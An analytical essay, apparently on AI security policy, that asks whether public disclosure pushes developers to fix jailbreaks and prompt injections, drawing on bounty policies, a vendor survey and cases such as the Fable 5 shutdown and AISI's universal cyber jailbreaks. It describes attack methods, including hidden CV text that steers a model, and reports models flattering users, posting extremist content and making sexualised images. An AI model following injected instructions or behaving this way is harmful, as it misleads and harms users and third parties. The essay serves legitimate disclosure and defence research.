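Google excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty programme, which is the best-known refusal to treat them like software bugs. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024) gives three reasons. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its harm is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a bug, but it is hard to say when two jailbreaks are the same. A model may also have infinitely many possible jailbreaks, so "fully mitigating them may be completely infeasible".

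Only the last of these is about fixing. The remark about sessions is about who gets hurt. Google (2023) had already made a related judgement about harm in October 2023, when it excluded reports of getting an AI product to answer a harmful question if the answer was already online.

Bounty staff have to identify duplicate reports. With a memory bug, they can check whether two reports lead to the same faulty lines of code. Two jailbreak prompts with no words in common may exploit the same weakness, but staff can't trace that weakness to particular lines to confirm it.

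Google also found AI reports hard to reproduce, even with a clear description and a video. Closely related models answer differently, and later tuning can make a behaviour disappear and come back. Google's staff couldn't tell whether a report was wrong or the behaviour occurs only once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, a tester who tries 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.99 to the power of 100), and needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For the same reason, 100 attempts without the behaviour after an update would be only weak evidence of a fix.

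Google kept this position when it launched a separate AI bounty programme in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, and Google said a reward programme isn't "the right format" for problems with content. The programme does pay up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data.

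Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's claim that these problems need long-term work across several disciplines. They say some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a narrower objection, that Google should probably pay for jailbreaks that extract dangerous information.

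But deciding what to pay for is different from deciding what publication can achieve. Google also wrote that "we buy bugs, not silence", and that it doesn't try to control which issues researchers disclose, though they must give it reasonable time to fix a bug if they want a reward. Since Google pays nothing for a jailbreak, a researcher who publishes one immediately gives up no money. In that sense, Google's exclusion leaves more disclosure pressure in place than OpenAI's bounty with an NDA does. The researcher still takes a legal risk, because testing a model for harmful output can violate the developer's usage policy, and the usual promises not to sue may not cover such testing.

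### A flaw without a patch

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, gives the technical argument that some AI flaws have no patch. In his example of prompt injection, a recruiter asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements, but the CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it.

Security engineers tend to compare this with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A website builds a database command that includes whatever a visitor typed into a form, and if the visitor typed a command, the database runs it. The fix is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database can never read the text as an instruction. This removes the flaw from that query completely.

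A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the developer's instructions and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to prioritize the instructions, or mark which parts are data, but David C regards these as attempts to impose a distinction the system doesn't have. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated". He would rather limit what the model can do, for example by denying a model that reads strangers' emails any tool that a stranger shouldn't control.

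If he is right, publishing a flaw can't speed up a patch, because there is no patch to release. OpenAI made a similar point about its models in general, saying that their security problems are not standalone vulnerabilities that engineers can fix directly. CSET had earlier described machine-learning flaws as harder to identify precisely than software flaws but often easy to exploit, a particularly bad combination for a vendor facing a deadline.

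However, a developer can respond to a flaw without removing it. Willison (2025), who helped coin the term "prompt injection", quotes an *Economist* article about the delivery company DPD, which switched off its customer-service chatbot in January 2024 after customers found that they could make it swear. DPD responded to the embarrassment even though it had nothing to patch. David C's history of SQL injection is also less discouraging than his conclusion. By his account, people first described the attack in the 1990s, it peaked around 2010, and a decade of breaches led to better defaults that changed how programmers built websites and have made the attack rare.

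OpenAI's position has moved too. In March 2026 it opened a public bounty for safety and abuse problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the bounty covers prompt injection by third parties and that OpenAI's own teams sort the submissions. So the company no longer thinks a flaw needs a direct fix to be worth paying for, although it still does the grading itself.

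### When publication arms misusers

The other half of the case against publishing is that a jailbreak could help malicious readers as soon as it appears. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want more disclosure, accept that someone could use a newly published jailbreak to extract dangerous information before the developer fixes it, and that NDAs help prevent this. They also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

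Suppose a secret jailbreak does *a* units of harm a week and a published one does *b*. If the developer has a constant chance *p* of fixing the secret one each week, it lasts 1/*p* weeks on average and does *a*/*p* units of harm. Publication multiplies the chance of a fix by a hazard ratio *h*, so the published jailbreak does *b*/(*hp*) units. Immediate publication therefore reduces total harm only when *h* is greater than *b*/*a*, meaning that it speeds up the fix by a larger factor than it raises the weekly harm.

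If *h* is 2.37, as estimated for software, publishing immediately is the better choice as long as it multiplies weekly harm by less than 2.37. Nobody has measured *h* for jailbreaks. If it is 1, because there is no patch to speed up, any extra misuse makes publishing a mistake. If it is 5, publishing could be right even if misuse quadruples.

A believable threat to publish makes the developer hurry while the jailbreak is still secret. The harm is then *a*/(*hp*), which is less than *a*/*p* whenever *h* is above 1. So the danger of arming misusers is a good argument against immediate publication, but it doesn't justify permanent secrecy, since an embargo with an end date would be enough. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object for this reason to NDAs that cover jailbreaks the developer has already resolved.

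A developer could reply that "resolved" overstates what its fix did. If the fix stopped the reported prompt but not a reworded version, publishing the original would still show people where to look. A permanent NDA makes some sense if fixes don't last, but then the developer can't also cite the number of resolved reports as evidence that its model is safe.

Jailbreaks can reach attackers even if the researchers who find them don't publish them. Anthropic has written that a malicious researcher with no legitimate, well-paid place to report a jailbreak may be tempted to sell it. FAR.AI found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models it tested by combining simple techniques that were already public. For those two models, hiding one more prompt protects almost nobody. Secrecy matters much more for models that are hard to jailbreak, because a new universal jailbreak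 for them is rare and valuable.

The two halves of this case are somewhat at odds. If jailbreaks matter little because they affect one user's session and yield answers that are already online, publishing them does little damage. If they give terrorists weapons instructions, publishing them is dangerous, but the developer also has a strong reason to ask for reports and fix the flaws. Google makes the first argument and the NDAs on weapons-related findings rest on the second, so no company contradicts itself. The arguments apply to different jailbreaks, so a policy that treats all jailbreaks alike will be wrong about some.

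### A test on 264 vendors

If developers refuse jailbreak reports because nobody can patch a jailbreak, their policies should show it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) took 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products in nine categories. They searched bug bounty platforms, websites and search engines for each company's rules on reporting flaws, found 168 sets of rules, and classified how each one covered AI.

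No reporting channel turned up for 96 of the 264 companies (36%). Another 40% ran a bounty programme, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 21 companies gave little more than an email address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that make models, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% lacked a channel.

The policies that did mention AI listed some types of flaw as in scope, meaning the company accepts reports of them, and others as out of scope.

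| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying the model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 27% for jailbreaks is three of eleven companies, so if one more of them accepted jailbreaks, it would be 36%. It is not a share of the 264 companies or of the 48 that mention AI. Most companies said nothing about jailbreaks.

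The table fits poorly with the idea that companies refuse what they can't fix. Prompt injection is the flaw on the list most likely to have no patch, yet companies accept it 71% of the time. Companies' stated reasons for excluding AI flaws don't fit the idea well either. Across all the exclusions, eight companies cited too little demonstrated impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five said they couldn't reproduce such reports reliably, four accepted the risk as low, and only two said a patch wasn't possible. But a company may rather call a problem minor than admit it can't solve it.

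Who gets hurt explains the order better, though not perfectly. Companies nearly always accept reports of model extraction, which takes their intellectual property, and of access to customers' data. Prompt injection harms their users, while a jailbreak mostly harms outsiders. This fits the importance of *s*, the developer's share of the harm. Hallucinations are an exception because they also harm users but come last. Several companies treat them as normal behavior for language models.

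Some acceptances are also narrower than they appear in the table. One policy counts an AI flaw only when the model's output changes a victim's account or data. A company with that rule can fix the account system and leave the model as vulnerable to prompt injection as before, which is more or less what David C recommends. So the figure for prompt injection doesn't show that companies think they can eliminate it.

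Companies' policies also differ from their behaviour. Piao and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had patched a prompt injection flaw although its policy never mentioned AI. They counted a company as having no channel when they couldn't find one, and their data end in August 2025, before OpenAI's safety bounty opened. Most importantly, they didn't measure how long any fix took. They found that companies that exclude AI flaws of any kind rarely give the lack of a patch as the reason. But they didn't count the reasons for jailbreaks separately, and the only company whose reasons for rejecting jailbreaks they quote is Google, which said that full mitigation may be infeasible. This finding is weak support for Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who think the reporting system is at fault, and it can't show that a better system would speed up fixes.

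Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving these companies. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation another 15%, but few companies invite reports about these problems. Such failures reach the news without a researcher's report, so if publicity alone were enough, developers would be under the most pressure over the problems their policies are least likely to cover.

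### A quick block of the published example

A developer under pressure may also choose a quick fix that doesn't help much. David C warns against defences that look for known bad phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly. In security terms, such a filter stops an exploit, which is one working way of using a flaw, but leaves the vulnerability that made the exploit possible. He is advising people who build products and doesn't discuss disclosure. But if his warning also applies to jailbreaks, a developer could easily meet a disclosure deadline by adding such a filter.

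Piao and colleagues hold a similar view for different reasons. They worry that AI companies are selling products that the companies admit nobody can fix directly, and will rely on protection added afterwards, as the software industry did. They add that companies and academics both benefit from an endless cycle of proposing defences and breaking them. Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security at Ulster University whom Rowe quotes, likewise thinks that disclosure alone "is not enough" and that the difficulty is making defences keep pace.

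An example with invented numbers shows why a sensible developer might choose the poor fix. Leaving a published jailbreak in place would cost the developer 10 units in bad press. It can block the published wording for 1 unit, or spend 20 on retraining that blocks the whole method. Retraining would also prevent 40 units of later harm from reworded versions, but the developer would bear only 4 of those units, so its net cost for retraining is 16. It chooses the block, although retraining would be much better for society. Doubling the bad press to 20 wouldn't change its choice, because either fix ends the bad press.

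Publicity therefore speeds up the easiest fix, which also satisfies journalists, since they usually check whether the published prompt still works. A deadline has the same weakness if it only requires that the reported example stop working. So do the statistics on fix times that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published, because a company that blocks one phrase in a day would look better than one that spends two months on a real repair.

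Giving developers more time might not help either. Arora, Telang and Xu found that a longer period before publication doesn't always produce a better software patch. In the invented example, the developer would choose the 1-unit block no matter how much time it had.

The developer's choice does change if it expects researchers to come back. Suppose that each reworded version costs the developer another 10 units in bad press before it adds another 1-unit block. After one return visit, blocking has cost 12 units, which is still less than retraining. After two, it has cost 23, which is more than retraining at the start would have cost. Repeated public testing could therefore push developers towards the better fix, provided that researchers are free to publish their follow-ups and that a better fix exists. NDAs prevent researchers from publishing follow-ups, and David C's argument casts doubt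 on whether a better fix exists.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also say that a quick fix need not be narrow. If a developer can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, the quick fix may also be a good one.

### Where the disagreement lies

Whether the pressure carries over depends largely on what counts as a fix. David C and Google are surely right that nobody can promise to remove every jailbreak or prompt injection. But a safeguard that makes an attack take ten times as much effort is useful, and if it counts as a fix, pressure could get developers to build it sooner.

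People also disagree about how much publication adds to the harm (*b*/*a* in the inequality above) compared with how much time it saves (*h*). Neither side has a figure for either. People who worry about weapons instructions expect *b*/*a* to be very large, and they may well be right about the few universal jailbreaks that reliably produce them, but the ratio hardly matters for a prompt that makes a chatbot swear.

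Barton-Cooper and Gleave also disagree with Google about the scarcity of reporting channels. They see it as the reason jailbreaks stay unfixed. Google thinks it follows from the nature of jailbreaks, and that a new channel would fill up with reports that staff can't reproduce or tell apart. Anthropic could help settle this, because it runs an open programme for cyber jailbreaks and a secret one for weapons. If it published the time from report to fix in both, and how often reworded jailbreaks still worked after a fix, outsiders could see whether the open programme gets faster fixes and whether those fixes work. The two programmes cover different risks, so the comparison would be rough.

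## How developers responded when flaws became public

No AI developer seems to publish how long it takes to fix reported flaws, as Google Project Zero does for software, so the evidence on how developers respond comes from individual cases. The table lists twelve. Most of the dates come from the developers' own statements, so the developers chose what to leave out. "First measure" means the company's first action that changed what people could get from the model, whether or not it dealt with the cause.

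| Flaw | Developer learned of it | Flaw became public | First measure | Kind of measure | Who was pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT recites its training data | August 30, 2023 | November 28, 2023 | Undated; journalists noticed it in December 2023 | Refusal of the published request | Researchers with a 90-day deadline |
| GPT-4o flatters its users | Days after its release on April 24–25, 2025 | The same days | April 27, 2025 | New system instructions, then a return to the old version | Users and press |
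| Grok raises one political subject in unrelated replies | May 14, 2025 | May 14, 2025 | By May 15, 2025 | Corrected instructions, then new staff controls | Users and press |
| Attack that takes over ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | September 12, 2025 | Within one business day of the report | Software fix | US government testers |
| Weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards | May to August 2025 | September 12, 2025 | During testing, undated | Product changes, enforcement changes, classifier training | British government testers |
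| Grok posts antisemitic messages | July 8, 2025 | July 8, 2025 | July 8, 2025 | Bot suspended, then faulty instructions removed | Users and press |
| Universal jailbreak of an xAI model | October 2025 | August 3, 2026, without the method | None known | None known | One researcher, with no deadline |
| Grok makes sexualised images of real people | Around New Year 2026 | Around New Year 2026 | January 9, 2026 | Feature limited to paying users, then a block | Press, regulators, governments |
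| Universal cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5 | Before April 23, 2026 | April 23, 2026 | By April 23, 2026 | Several safeguard updates | British government testers |
| Claimed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 | Week of June 9, 2026 | Week of June 9, 2026 | None announced | Anthropic disputed the claim | One hacker and the trade press |
| Amazon's technique against Claude Fable 5 | June 12, 2026, at the latest | June 12, 2026 | June 12, 2026 | Access suspended, then a new classifier | US government |
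| Universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol | Before July 9, 2026 | July 9, 2026 | By July 9, 2026 | Blocks for the reported jailbreaks | British government testers |

### The Claude Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Because Fable 5 was for general release, Anthropic gave it stronger safeguards, mainly classifiers that block risky cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

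Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) reports that Amazon took this to the US Commerce Department instead of to Anthropic, although it is Anthropic's largest outside investor. Anthropic says only that the government "became aware" of the report. If the newspaper is right, Amazon skipped the private stage of coordinated disclosure and went to a body that could restrict the product.

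The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12. It used export controls to bar every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check anyone's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers. Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute, and the replies stopped at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*).

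Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, complaining that the order gave no details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The company had seen a report that it took to be the basis of the order, and said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that applying the government's standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

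By June 30 Anthropic had test results to support this. Weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to its strongest models and had reached only the "safety margin", probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution.

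Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they show only that the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were easy to find. A government would probably worry more about whether the same technique would also have got Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed nothing of the kind. It also says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, but Anthropic is the source for that too. In July Anthropic published a detailed list of what its classifiers should and should not block, which puts finding vulnerabilities that other models can find in a low-risk category. The list supports Anthropic's reading of the Amazon report, but the company wrote it up in this form after the dispute.

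Anthropic fixed the flaw anyway by training a new classifier with the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, had returned to some US organisations after the government approved this on June 26, presumably because officials could vet its few users. The controls ended 18 days after the order, a period that included negotiations and government testing, so the classifier took at most that long.

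Critics objected to different parts of the episode. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, called Fable 5 the "supposed safe version" of Anthropic's more dangerous model and noted how quickly somebody got past the restriction. To him, the broken promise matters even if the result was minor. Moussouris thought the model had done nothing wrong. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure advocates at disclose.io, complained that officials had decided the matter at their own discretion, without a statute or public comments. Anthropic had made a similar complaint, though it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a proper legal process.

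This is the clearest case of a developer changing a safeguard under pressure, but the pressure came from a government order, not from publication. Amazon had not published the technique. The public heard about it because Anthropic had to explain why its product was no longer available. Under the order, Anthropic lost all sales of Fable 5 each day it lacked a fix that satisfied the government, so it hardly mattered that a developer normally bears only a small share of a jailbreak's harm (*s* in the earlier inequality).

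### A public claim in the same week

In the week Fable 5 launched, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the hacker posted screenshots of its answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what were supposedly its system instructions. This was ordinary full disclosure, and it got plenty of attention.

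Anthropic replied that the hacker had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a weakness of nearly all language models. It did not consider this a jailbreak of its safety systems, because the separate classifiers kept working. It said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that anyone could look up. It also said it had reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got dangerous material past its safeguards. The model's instructions had leaked too, but Anthropic later declared such leaks outside the scope of its cyber safeguards, since it publishes the instructions itself.

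Within a week, Anthropic faced two claims against the same model and judged both to be minor. It trained a classifier in response to one and announced no change in response to the other. The obvious difference is the government order. The comparison is imperfect because the claims concerned different behaviour and Anthropic may have adjusted something without saying so. But it fits the view that publicity alone has little effect on a developer that can plausibly say nothing serious happened.

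### Flaws that government testers reported in private

Some of the fastest fixes in the table followed private reports. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two sets of these fixes.

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's team found two ordinary software vulnerabilities but at first thought they were useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team then combined them with an attack that hijacked the model itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the agent's computer for that session and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

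That is a very fast patch, counting from the private report, but it is weak evidence about jailbreaks. The attack needed every link in its chain to work, and two of those links were conventional software flaws. OpenAI could have stopped it by correcting code, even if the model remained easy to hijack.

The other set of reports concerns flaws in AI models themselves. From May 2025 AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and the two teams met about once a week while OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and then GPT-5. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI made engineering changes to the product, changed how it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further. By the end, a universal attack required sophisticated methods and set off many warnings, and AISI judged the safeguards much stronger. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the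 testers, so a real attacker who set off that many warnings would probably have been banned before finishing.

OpenAI gives no dates for the individual fixes. NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, confirmed that the testing led OpenAI and Anthropic to make concrete improvements, but it referred readers to the companies' own posts for details. OpenAI also chose which examples to describe, and a company writing about a successful partnership would naturally include a flaw it fixed in a day.

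The 2026 records reflect less well on developers. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.5, which describes its safety tests, on April 23. According to OpenAI, AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak that drew harmful answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had then updated its safeguards several times, but it gave AISI a wrongly configured version, so AISI could not check whether the final set-up worked. The public learned of the flaw and the unverified fix on the same day.

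OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026) shows the same pattern. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. Four private testing firms had started work on June 3, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before the launch.

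OpenAI's launch date worked a little like a disclosure deadline, because OpenAI knew it would publish a system card with the release and that readers would ask what it had done about AISI's findings. But OpenAI wrote the card and chose the date itself, whereas a software vendor usually agrees a deadline with whoever reported the flaw. The card also gave no details that would help an attacker.

The pressure on a developer can depend only weakly on how severe a flaw is. Amazon's technique against Fable 5 was narrow, yet the government took the model off the market. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol were universal, which is why *Policy Pulse* called its result "arguably worse", but that model went on general sale with the findings in its documentation. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 Sol to vetted partners from June 26 at the government's request, and the White House approved a wider release on July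 8.

There are reasons to treat the cases differently. As they worked, AISI's testers could see the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, the exact wording of its policies and the classifiers' verdicts, all of which would be hidden from an outside attacker. They also found the jailbreaks before the general launch, so OpenAI had time to block the ones they reported. Still, a developer could not conclude from these two cases that worse flaws bring worse consequences.

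### An unanswered report and Anthropic's two channels

Barton-Cooper's October 2025 report to xAI, which drew only an automated reply, is the case in the table that comes closest to testing private reporting without leverage. He had no government backing and set no publication date. The public learned of the report in August 2026, when Barton-Cooper and Gleave described it without disclosing the method. The evidence is one researcher's account of one email, and xAI may have changed its safeguards without telling him.

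Anthropic runs both a closed and an open programme, which allows a closer comparison. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives the terms of the closed one, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the open one, which followed the Fable 5 shutdown.

| Term | Closed programme for weapons-related findings | Open programme for cyber jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Researchers whom Anthropic accepts | Anyone |
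| What qualifies | Universal jailbreaks that answer Anthropic's own set of harmful biological questions | Potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
| Payment | Up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | None |
| NDA | Required | None |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's express consent, even after a fix | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Telling other developers | Only with Anthropic's express consent | Allowed |
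| Grading | Internal rubric, at Anthropic's sole discretion | Draft severity scale that Anthropic has published |

The closed programme's description asks for answers to biological questions, so a researcher whose method works on chemical weapons questions has no obvious place to report it. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but almost nothing else, while Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely.

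Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, and the timing supports this, because Anthropic announced the open channel in the same post as the return of Fable 5. The subject matter could also explain part of the difference. When someone publishes a software vulnerability, defenders can patch their systems, and Anthropic cites the security community's view that defenders gain more from such reports than attackers do. No similar patch can protect people from a pathogen, which is a good reason to keep methods secret.

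The open channel also has limits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention no fixed date, like Project Zero's, after which researchers may publish if the company stalls. Under its general bounty rules, Anthropic similarly supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation.

Anthropic's draft severity scale could add to the pressure that disclosure creates. It scores a cyber jailbreak on how much it helps an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can obtain it. Anthropic proposes to use the total to decide how urgently to respond. A technique that is already public gets the full score for availability, while one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential can get zero. Publishing a jailbreak would therefore raise its score and could lead Anthropic to treat it as more urgent than if the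 researcher had kept it confidential.

But the scale gives the lowest score to any jailbreak that adds nothing to attackers' existing tools, however many people have read about it. Both Fable 5 claims would probably get that score, on Anthropic's account of them. Anthropic can raise a score at its discretion, for example when it has no quick way to block a technique, but it can't lower one. So under this scale, publication would speed up the response to jailbreaks that Anthropic already considers useful to attackers, but not to those whose harm it disputes.

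### Failures that users saw first

An embargo depends on whoever finds the flaw keeping it secret. When a model misbehaves in ordinary use, thousands of people may find the flaw at once, and many post screenshots before the developer knows about it.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best documented example. OpenAI gave the timetable the following month in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, including when they were angry or about to do something impulsive. OpenAI changed the system instructions late on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

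Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its formal evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had gone well, then changed course after three days of public complaints. This is probably the best evidence in the table that publicity can move a developer when a private report fails. However, the testers had only a vague feeling, which is much weaker evidence of a flaw than a weekend of examples from users.

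Grok, xAI's chatbot, went wrong in public at least three times. On May 14, 2025, it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. The next day xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions and promised to publish them, review changes more strictly and have staff monitor the bot around the clock. On July 8 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, the social network that xAI owned, and the company suspended the bot. On July 12 xAI said that an update had restored outdated instructions for 16 hours, which made the bot echo extremist posts. It thanked the users who had pointed out the problem.

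These responses took hours or days, compared with the average of 61 days that vendors took to fix flaws reported by Project Zero. The main reason is probably that the companies had only just caused the failures, so they could undo a recent change and return to a version they knew. A jailbreak normally exploits something that earlier versions also had, so reverting to one of them would not fix it.

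xAI took longer to address the image scandal of early 2026. From late December, users got Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or less. On January 9 xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers, so fewer people could make such images, but Grok still produced them for subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and on January 12 the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X. On January 14 X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers, and that it would block some other image requests in countries where they were illegal.

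The order of events suggests that publicity prompted a partial measure and governments prompted a stronger one, but it doesn't prove this, because press coverage was also growing throughout.

### Coordinated disclosure on the software pattern

One older case closely followed the usual routine for software flaws. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that a particular kind of request made ChatGPT recite text from its training data, including people's contact details. The researchers told OpenAI on August 30, 2023, and published on November 28, 90 days later. In early December, the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT was refusing the request used in the attack as a possible breach of its terms.

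The case shows that AI researchers could set a disclosure deadline and keep to it. It's less useful as evidence of what the deadline achieved, because it isn't known whether OpenAI made the change during the embargo or only after publication. ChatGPT also had fewer safeguards then than today's products do, and the researchers could publish because the flaw exposed memorised text and gave no help with weapons.

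In July 2026, the security company Wiz disclosed that a malicious code repository could make the approval window misleading in six AI coding assistants, so that users agreed to changes outside the project they were working on. *Policy Pulse* summarises the companies' responses. Amazon and Cursor released fixes with CVE entries, and Google released a fix but its entry was still pending. Anthropic disputed that the flaw was a vulnerability, but nine days before receiving Wiz's report, it had added warnings that addressed the problem. Augment and Windsurf were still working on fixes.

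This is a software flaw in products built around models, and most of the vendors treated it as one. The private reports, fixes and catalogue entries resembled those for other software flaws. Even so, under much the same publicity, the outcomes ranged from a finished fix to a dispute over what counts as a flaw. How a company classifies the behaviour seems to matter a good deal, as when Anthropic called the Amazon report a borderline case.

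### Why these cases don't give a rate

The table can't reliably show how disclosure affects whether developers act or how fast, mainly because journalists are more likely to cover a flaw when the developer responds to it. Suppose that people publish 500 jailbreaks in a year and developers fix 100 of them within a month. Journalists write about 20 of the 500, including 15 that developers fixed. Counting only the famous cases would suggest that developers fixed 75%, when the true share is 20%. If developers had also fixed another 200 through silent updates, the true share would be 60%, and nobody outside the companies would know.

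The same problem is worse for private reports. We hear about them when a company describes a success or a frustrated researcher goes public, so we know about the one-day fix at OpenAI and the unanswered email to xAI but very little about the cases in between.

Several rows also lack a date for the report, the fix or both. Those with exact dates are mostly failures that the developer caused itself, which are also the easiest to reverse. "Fix" covers actions as different as suspending a product, rewriting a paragraph of instructions and training a classifier. Twelve cases chosen by fame can show that a response is possible, and sometimes what triggered it. Estimating how much sooner a developer acts because a flaw is public would require a large and fairly uniform sample, like the one Arora and colleagues had for software.

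### Telling the pressures apart

Publication is rarely the only pressure on a developer, and in these cases it was often the weakest. The clearest example of publication without other pressure is the hacker's claim against Fable 5, which the developer rebutted. Developers acted quickly on the Grok posts and the GPT-4o update, but in those cases the public was made up of customers who disliked the product they were using.

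Governments can make a developer's loss from delay as large as they like, and they also choose the remedy. In June 2026, the US government chose one that cut off everyone who was using Fable 5 legitimately. Because officials can act on a private report, their pressure doesn't depend on publication. It can even encourage secrecy, since a developer who has seen what happened to Anthropic may want to keep the next report private. Some laws discourage such secrecy. Illinois has passed one that, starting in 2028, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to officials within 72 hours, whether or not a researcher goes public (*Policy Pulse*).

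Customers can push for a repair or against one. Companies in finance and health care lost access to Fable 5 without notice, and they wanted it back more than they wanted a better classifier. Before the shutdown, many users had already complained to Anthropic that its safeguards blocked too much. A jailbreak fix that blocks more harmless requests annoys paying customers, so their pressure may slow such repairs. But customer pressure sped up the fix for sycophancy, although users in OpenAI's trial had liked the flattering version.

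Investors follow what customers and governments do. The Miami Herald cites a fall of about 3.7% in a crypto exchange contract that let people bet on Anthropic's value before the company listed its shares. That is roughly six times the average loss that Telang and Wattal found after the announcement of a software flaw. But the traders were reacting to the loss of a flagship product, and one price on a small market is weaker evidence than an event study.

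The press reports other people's findings and decides which to treat as news. It helped turn user complaints about Grok into a regulatory matter. It did much less with AISI's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached the news through a dry paragraph in a system card, after OpenAI had said it had dealt with the reported jailbreaks.

The effect of **liability** is the hardest to see in the dates. Developers do think about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm from their models, then withdrew its support after a public backlash. Fear of being sued could make a company fix a reported flaw quickly or, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect, discourage it from answering at all. xAI's silence after its automated reply is consistent with their suspicion, but an overworked safety team could also explain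 it.

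## What it takes to fix a model flaw, and how fast it can be done

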